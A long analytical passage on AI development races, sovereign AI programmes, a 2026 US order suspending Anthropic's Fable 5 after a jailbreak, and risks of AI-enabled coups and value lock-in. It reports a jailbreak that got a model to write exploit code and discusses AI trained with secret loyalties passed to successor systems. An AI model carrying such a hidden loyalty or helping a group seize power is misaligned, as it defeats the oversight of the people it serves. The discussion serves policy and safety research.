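Measuring what a new AI model can do without its refusals takes time, and a developer that fears a rival may not wait. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice between speed and safety, and in most of them the danger grows as competitors join. But the competitors in these models are companies or states with a real chance of finishing first, and few culturally distinct AI projects have such a chance.

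### Carelessness that buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams do no harm, however few precautions they take, because they never finish.

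The limit µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is small, the teams are about equally skilled and cutting corners on safety is the main way to win. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. One team considers lowering its level by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, which matters only if the team wins. It wins with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. No team can gain by changing its level when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

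s = µ / (en)

or at total safety if µ is larger than en. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Adding teams lowers the risk a team takes on by cutting corners, but doesn't change what it gains by doing so. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is one in two with two teams and one in ten with ten. Its precautions therefore do less to protect it when there are more teams. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

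The formula depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so doubling either has the same effect. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1, and five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take every precaution if µ is 1. Who joins the race may therefore matter as much as how many do. Canada and South Korea would hardly regard each other's success as a catastrophe, but the United States and China might come close to doing so.

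More teams can even make the race safer if each knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team will probably win, so it can take precautions, and only weak teams skip them. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. If e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the formula for this case gives a 3.0 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. When skill matters little (µ = 1), the chance instead rises from 56 to 72 per cent.

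If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. That lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams, so the danger grows as teams are added.

### What a lab leaves out of its calculation

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models how fast companies will develop frontier AI. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Delay exposes the world to each generation of AI for longer, but it gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next one arrives.

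A disaster at any lab ruins all of them. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the earlier a lab finishes, the better its odds. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The answer for N labs is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same money a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. A disaster would ruin all N labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, one Nth of the total, so a month of delay has to remove N times as much danger before the lab thinks it worthwhile. The second part comes from the contest for the prize, where π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (half) and κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds (0.075 a month). For three labs, the two parts are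 0.75 and 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent together.

Under a common rule, all labs slow down equally, so none loses ground, and the rule is based on the whole danger. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25 per cent, whereas a racing lab would require a reduction 33 times as large. Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

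| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule in this model, labs would use almost none of their computing power to make models more capable, which is close to a pause. A government that would tolerate only a year of delay gets much less safety.

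When comparing different numbers of labs, Gan holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant, so the rise from 53 to 81 per cent comes from rivalry alone. If each extra lab also adds danger of its own, the labs may slow down as others join, but total danger still rises with each addition from one lab to five.

One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

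Gan's most surprising result is that labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately. Extra research then gives a lab no lead. It can only bring the same date forward for everyone, along with the danger, which is the trade-off a common rule weighs.

Gan's model seems to support Yann LeCun's plan for open AI models that every region can adapt. But publishing an AI model's weights does not reveal everything its makers know, and Gan notes that real releases come late and labs keep some research private. He also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control, but publishing a recipe might also help someone build a weapon, even if it slows the race between labs.

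The figures depend on the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent starting risk and on Gan's choice of κ, which was set so that three racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability. The model therefore assumes the speed of the race rather than predicting it. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to 3.8 per cent, compared with a reduction of 69 points from 75 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though for AI in general and not for a full-speed race. At low estimates of the risk, the direction of Gan's results is more reliable than their size.

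### Racing towards a loss

In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety, and as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed.

They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms still race, although they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

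Subsidies that give each firm more resources always bring AGI closer. They reduce the danger when the number of firms is below the critical size, because the extra money can pay for safety as well as speed, but increase it when the number is above. The effect of a government's support for a national champion therefore depends on how many rivals the champion has.

A new entrant can reduce the danger if a government designs it to be cautious, because private competitors may respond by becoming more careful. This is the best theoretical argument for a national project in this literature. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. But a private firm will respond only to a project that affects its own chances in the race, and the Swiss model, Apertus, is far from the frontier.

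*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2026) models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI, where the first to succeed takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the harm cancels out when each rival compares moving first with moving second. A worse catastrophe therefore widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which both rush to deploy at an expected loss, without making either rival more careful.

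Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, although nobody could collect compensation after the worst disasters. Tan also proposes that rivals agree to share the gains from winning, so that coming second is no longer ruinous.

### When rivals restrain each other

Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that your rival will deploy regardless of what you do. If your restraint can make your rival slow down, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, because waiting makes it less likely.

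In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, as it would if researchers kept learning how to control more capable systems. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Fudenberg and Koh look for patterns of behaviour that neither firm would want to abandon.

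If the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they pace themselves, which means keeping to the safety threshold when neither is ahead. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public agreement could matter most here, because it could change those expectations without penalties.

Suppose that two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 40 per cent a year if both race, and that safety advances at a quarter of full development speed. If both firms slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. Racing adds 30 points of growth, so both firms do better by pacing together only if racing brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 30 per cent a year. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that profit-seeking firms may accept a danger that the public would find intolerable,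 because the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster.

Faster progress in safety research makes pacing more likely but never rules out a race. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not examine competition among more than two parties.

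*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. It assumes that each either pauses completely or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether it does depends on the "winner's advantage", which includes how hostile the rivals are and how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military one. A government may prefer a moratorium to a risky victory if it considers defeat bad but survivable, but it has little reason to pause if it considers defeat as bad as extinction.

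### People and machines in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, and the leader won a large prize. But the more often the leader had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

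The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In their most detailed analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

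The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that recklessness spreads between players, but only weak evidence that players who are behind are more reckless.

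A setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risks, but an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. All the races had two players, so the experiment can't show whether adding competitors makes people less careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in place of people, and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and each model behaved differently. Some models could recall the rules but still lost track of the race, so their choices may not have been strategic. There is therefore no good experimental evidence that races with more competitors are more reckless, although the theory mostly predicts it.

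### Is a local model in the race?

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, find that only the most competitive teams enter a winner-take-all race in which every entrant must invest. They expect few contestants because AGI is hard to build. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work with a similar result: a competitor that discovers it is far behind may stop pursuing the prize, which lowers the risk for everyone.

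In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a team clearly behind the first two does not affect the danger, because it does not change the leader's margin over the second. Test scores make the capabilities of released models roughly public, and the best Korean model trails the leading American and Chinese ones, so it does not reduce anyone's lead. Gan's model assumes that each added lab has as much computing power as the others, but SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on a small fraction of the chips the leading developers use.

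A fine-tuned model for Thai hospitals or Egyptian schools is even further from the race. Its developer competes for customers, and this kind of competition can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model and several firms that build competing products on it. In one example, travel agencies use the model to answer customers and lose money when their chatbots give bad legal advice. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs than its rivals and can take business from them. The firms therefore usually invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

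The company that supplies the model may invest too little in safety, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. If this is right, competition between local developers could reduce everyday harms while the foreign makers of Llama or Qwen neglect weaknesses that all the local versions inherit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only accidents that customers notice and firms pay for, so the result does not contradict the race models.

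Local AI models could even slow the race by making it less profitable. In Gan's model, if the winner's prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, three racing labs devote 8 per cent of their computing power to capability instead of 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. Gan doesn't discuss national programmes, but governments that reserve hospitals, schools and ministries for domestic suppliers shrink the market the winner could capture, which should weaken the incentive to hurry. The effect would be small unless large economies did this.

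A local project can still join the race, as LG AI Research hopes to do, and several middle powers could pool their AI chips to compete. Such a project would also have its own view of how dangerous the race is, which could worsen the unilateralist's curse. The race models above leave this out because their contestants agree about the danger and differ only in their goals.

### The prize that only states can win

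A government may fear losing the race much more than a company does. A company that loses the race loses money, and its customers may come back, but in Tan's model the country that comes second loses its sovereignty, because the winner can dominate it militarily and economically. Even a small chance of controlling AGI then seems better than none. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

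Most sovereign AI programmes aim at independence, which a country can achieve with a model that is good enough for its own needs. South Korea, for example, does not need a better model than the United States has to keep its tax offices running. Its aims could change if officials came to believe that only a leading model guarantees security. If every national project competed to build the leading model, adding one would be more dangerous than adding a company.

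A small programme could also raise the danger without entering the race, by frightening the countries that lead it, but the evidence for this is thin. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The programmes of India, South Korea and Switzerland are not part of either race.

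The United States has loosened its rules, but officials justified this by the rivalry with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind his predecessor's order that AI companies report basic safety information. Six months later, the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson think the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running. If they are right, the belief in a race has already weakened safety rules, and smaller countries played no part in this.

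There is better evidence that the leading states affect the smaller ones. The American order against Fable was an attempt to control a dangerous system, but it also strengthened the case for national models abroad.

National projects could also make the race more dangerous by exaggerating their progress. According to earlier work cited in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a competitor that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. National champions have commercial and political reasons to overstate how close they are to the frontier, and a leading state that believed them might hurry needlessly.

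### The calls to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They also report that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that already lead.

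The leaders agreed on much less than a slower pace. The news agency ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Amodei proposed three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step alone without falling behind, but it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House later that month sets no limit on speed.

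The American companies didn't all agree that a slowdown was necessary, either. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need one and cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of caution. So a handful of companies under one government, with similar staff and technology, could not agree on a common pace within the month. It was a short test, but it suggests that having fewer countries in the race would not be enough to stop it.

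The race models can explain why firms publicly support common rules while still moving fast themselves. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may favour such rules not only because they care about the public, but also because the rules free them from the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first. But a rule that fixes everyone's pace also protects the leaders' position, as critics suspect the leaders intend, so a firm's support for a rule doesn't reveal its motive.

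The evaluators could still help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to pace themselves if they can see each other's latest capabilities, and an evaluator inside a lab could notice a hidden lead early. But that works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and Gan notes that the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

National projects that trail the leaders might not have to join a pacing agreement at first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, a firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits. A similar arrangement between countries would let South Korea or India continue while the American and Chinese leaders paused, so the first agreement would need only a few parties. It would also address the complaint that pacing freezes the current ranking.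 But the leaders would have to accept losing their lead, and once the followers caught up, more governments would have to agree on a common speed.

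## Do many systems keep control and values from settling in one place?

A government that can slow its leading AI companies also has power over everyone who uses their products. The United States used this power for eighteen days in June 2026, and both supporters and critics of diversity can cite the episode as evidence. Researchers worry about much worse outcomes, in which a few people use AI to take over a state or make their own values permanent.

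### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the matter escalated on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials in a call about something else.

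According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said that at one o'clock the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had cut off every customer, including Americans.

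David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's reasons over the weekend. He said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the danger was serious. The company said it had only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that the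 standard used against Fable would stop almost every new model.

The government allowed around 100 American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, to report serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

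Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No law required Anthropic to get Fable approved before selling it, but after the order it needed the government's consent to resume sales.

### Two lessons from the same shutdown

For pluralists, the order showed how much power a single government has over AI. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. People in Paris and Delhi lost a service because of a dispute that did not involve their governments.

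Critics of diversity can answer that the government did what a government should be able to do. It believed a model was dangerous, and less than five hours after its letter arrived, nobody outside Anthropic could use the model. If twenty companies in twenty countries had been selling equivalent models, the government's letter would have removed only one of those models.

Anthropic's own tests support this second reading, although the company ran them to show that the jailbreak was harmless. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight succeeded. One was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect it. The order therefore did little to restrict this modest ability. It would have done more to restrict the skills that Anthropic says only Mythos has. Once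 several countries have models with those skills, no single government will be able to withdraw them all.

The shutdown was quick partly because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If it had published them, the government could not have recalled the copies, even if Fable had been the only model of its kind. Governments could still shut down models from five companies if all five kept their weights private, though this might require more than one government to act.

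### How other countries responded

The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. French politicians from the radical left to the far right drew the same conclusion, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. Gabriel Attal, leader of the centrist party Renaissance, called Anthropic America's Strait of Hormuz, referring to the narrow passage through which much of the world's oil travels. Jean-Luc Mélenchon's party, La France insoumise, also wanted United Nations negotiations on regulating AI.

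A senior Indian official said the government would try to restore access to Anthropic's models through diplomacy (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). The government was already planning to spend much more on domestic models.

Local developers had a commercial reason to welcome the argument for independence. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned users not to confuse access with ownership, as reported in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'*. He said Sarvam had trained its models on about 3,400 advanced chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* puts the leading laboratories' supply at hundreds of thousands, and in some cases more than a million.

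Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, did not want the state to spend tens of billions of dollars closing that gap. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he recommended that Indian organisations adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models. This would reduce India's dependence on Washington without making it equally dependent on Beijing, because nobody can withdraw weights that an Indian company has already downloaded, though China could stop publishing new ones.

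European researchers disagreed in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wants joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build competitors to Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

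### How AI could help a small group seize power

The order against Fable was public, and the government reversed it within three weeks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what might happen if somebody used much more capable AI to take power illegitimately and keep it.

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their decisions, and engineers to keep the power running. Any of these people can refuse, and when enough of them do, the attempt to take power fails. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

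Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make a takeover easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could hide a loyalty in an AI system during training, and the system could pass it on to successors it helped build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. The argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, so it establishes that a takeover is possible but not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

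Diversity is most useful against the risk that one group has sole access to powerful AI. If several countries and companies have comparable AI, defenders can find the same software flaws as attackers and anticipate the attackers' plans.

To limit the damage from an undetected secret loyalty, the three researchers recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's AI has a 2 per cent chance of carrying one. With a single supplier, there is a 2 per cent chance that the whole force is disloyal. With five independent suppliers, the chance that at least one supplier's AI is disloyal rises to 9.6 per cent, but each controls only a fifth of the force. Buying from five is safer only if the other four-fifths can stop the disloyal part. They might fail, because small forces have succeeded in past coups when nobody moved quickly against them.

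Diversity does much less to stop a head of state from replacing people with obedient machines. Domestic suppliers could refuse to build such machines, but the state can pressure them or seize their technology. Foreign AI systems would not protect the officials who lost their jobs.

### How values could become permanent

Even successful dictatorships have so far been temporary. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials stop believing in the cause, and foreign powers intervene. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes of change.

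A regime would first need an exact record of its values. Constitutions and scriptures are short, and later generations reinterpret them. A founder could instead leave behind an AI that answers new questions as the founder would have. The regime could store copies of this AI in many places and compare them to detect and repair damage. It could then run its institutions with AI systems that pursue those values, and check each new generation of systems against the stored original. These systems would not age, and the regime could replace any whose goals had drifted.

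The remaining threat to such an institution would come from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They present this as a possibility, without predicting or endorsing it.

Independent powers can prevent lock-in by refusing to join and staying strong enough to resist. But diversity does not protect against lock-in that those powers agree to, and governments might agree for a good reason, such as ending an arms race.

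Values could also settle without a ruler imposing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from their writing, repeats those beliefs to its users, and learns them again from what the users write. People may mistake the model's answers for new evidence when those answers partly repeat their own opinions.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can inflate confidence. A hundred people each make one observation, and a model combines them into an answer. If everyone treats the answer as new information, each person seems to have 101 observations. A model trained on their revised opinions would appear to draw on 10,100, although there are still only 100. Even if people give the model's answer only a tenth of its weight, the apparent total is 1,100. If the original observations were misleading, a few correct ones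 made later will hardly change anyone's mind.

Qiu and colleagues studied this loop in a formal model and in simulations, and found that moderate trust between people and the AI can be enough for a group to settle on a false belief. They also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, and found that the variety of concepts dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower.

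The drops are consistent with the loop but do not prove that it caused them. A new version may attract different users or lead people to use it differently, such as for more programming. The variety of concepts in a conversation is also only a rough measure of the variety of people's values.

Several assistants with separate users and training data would split the feedback loop into smaller ones, so one group's mistake need not spread to everyone. But a national assistant trained on its own citizens' conversations could still entrench that nation's mistakes.

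### Where diversity stops helping

CNAS found government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, not all of them democracies. If every government had an obedient AI system, perhaps no country would rule the world, but many rulers could become impossible to remove at home. National control could make this easier, because a state that trains its own model sets the restrictions itself, while a police force using a foreign model has to accept the foreign company's. Indonesian researchers testing chatbots classed support for regional separation as harmful, and a government could apply the same rule to systems that watch its citizens.

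Many systems may also hold similar values. Models from different companies give similar answers to open-ended requests, and many national models are built on Llama or Qwen. If two governments fine-tune the same model, each may add its own views on religion or national history but leave the model's other assumptions unchanged.

A large enough lead would make the other projects irrelevant. A rival that is a useful check today could fall that far behind without slowing down, if the leader sped up. Suppose a rival is eight months behind the frontier, about where CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the ability of the leading models doubled every four months by some measure, the leader would be ahead by a factor of four. If AI began to do most AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same eight months would mean a factor of 256.

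### Who controls the chips and the cloud

A country can train its own model and still need foreign chips to run it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index adds up the squares of every participant's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal rivals score 1,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

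| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, by company | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest of three companies) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

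The model market looks competitive by company, but the usage figure comes from OpenRouter, one service that passes requests to many models, and may not represent the whole market. Akimitsu also counts the organisations that released frontier models, using a much broader definition of the frontier than the one used for the race between leading laboratories. By that count, the index for companies in 2025 was about 490, the level that roughly twenty equal-sized competitors would produce.

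Counting by country gives a very different result. Akimitsu reports that the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so it may change. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000, equivalent to two and a half countries with equal shares.

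The cloud market shows the same difference. Its score of 1,410 is calculated with the three largest providers as separate competitors, but all three are American and subject to the same export controls. If they counted as one participant, the score would be at least 3,969 (63²).

Further up the supply chain, the bottlenecks are severe but spread across different countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China each control something others need, so none can easily build the most advanced AI alone. China used this kind of power when it required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. This dependence limits the strongest states but does little for countries that control no bottleneck.

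Akimitsu shows that such a check works by cutting off supply, not by raising the price. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent, but a chip that requires gallium cannot be made without it. A country that loses its chip supply can keep using the chips it has until they wear out or become obsolete, whereas Fable's users lost access within hours. Training a model domestically therefore gives real protection against a sudden shutdown, even if the chips come from abroad.

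### What would make a rival a real check

Rival systems keep control from settling in one place only if they are controlled independently. On 13 June 2026, a European bank that had relied on Fable could still choose from many models, but most of them depended on two governments. The US government could have cut off Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well, and the maker of Kimi K2.7 answers to the Chinese government.

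A rival also has to be capable enough for the task. A model that suits a tax office may be too weak to defend a country against an attack by the best AI. In a statement published by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral AI, the leading European developer, had "fallen far behind" in the past two years. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, claimed in May that his company's models or Chinese ones could find the same software flaws as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Anthropic's tests partly support him, since weaker models reproduced the minor findings in Amazon's report, but the tests do not show that those models could match Mythos on harder attacks.

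Finally, users have to be able to switch. The National Law Review advises companies to check their data rules, promises to customers and industry regulations before moving work to another model. A hospital that starts these checks after a shutdown will not have a replacement in time. Mensch advised the French army not to let Mythos scan its code, saying the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. He sells the alternative, but leaving a supplier is difficult.

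Few customers prepare to switch models. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. A government could make switching practical by requiring hospitals and banks to test a second model regularly, which would cost much less than training one.

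A world with these three features would not need dozens of frontier projects. Going from one project to two equal ones under separate governments halves the concentration index, from 10,000 to 5,000, and going from two to four halves it again. Going from ten to twenty lowers it by only 500 points. If each project has an independent 2 per cent risk of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one is 4 per cent with two projects, 7.8 per cent with four and 18.3 per cent with ten. The index does not measure the chance of tyranny, and two powers could collude or one could defeat the other, so three or four would be a stronger check than two. But the first few independent rivals provide most of the protection against concentrated control, while each additional one raises the risk of an accident.

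Even the first few systems have a drawback, because a rival can act as a check only while it keeps up. In September 2026 Mensch told CNBC that Mistral would not slow down, and he called the American debate about AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). A company that sells independence from the leading laboratories has little reason to accept a limit on the pace of development that those laboratories propose.

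## Can safety standards be shared across different cultures?

A common safety floor is a small set of rules against catastrophic harm that all developers follow, whatever else they choose differently. Even a developer that refuses to slow down, as Mistral does, might agree never to help anyone make a biological weapon. Each society would still decide how its AI discusses religion, politics or family life.

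Yann LeCun holds a version of this middle position, since he accepts minimum guardrails to which each community could add its own. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for governments, with one global framework for evaluating frontier AI and compatible national rules that leave each state's sovereignty intact.

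### The case for a floor

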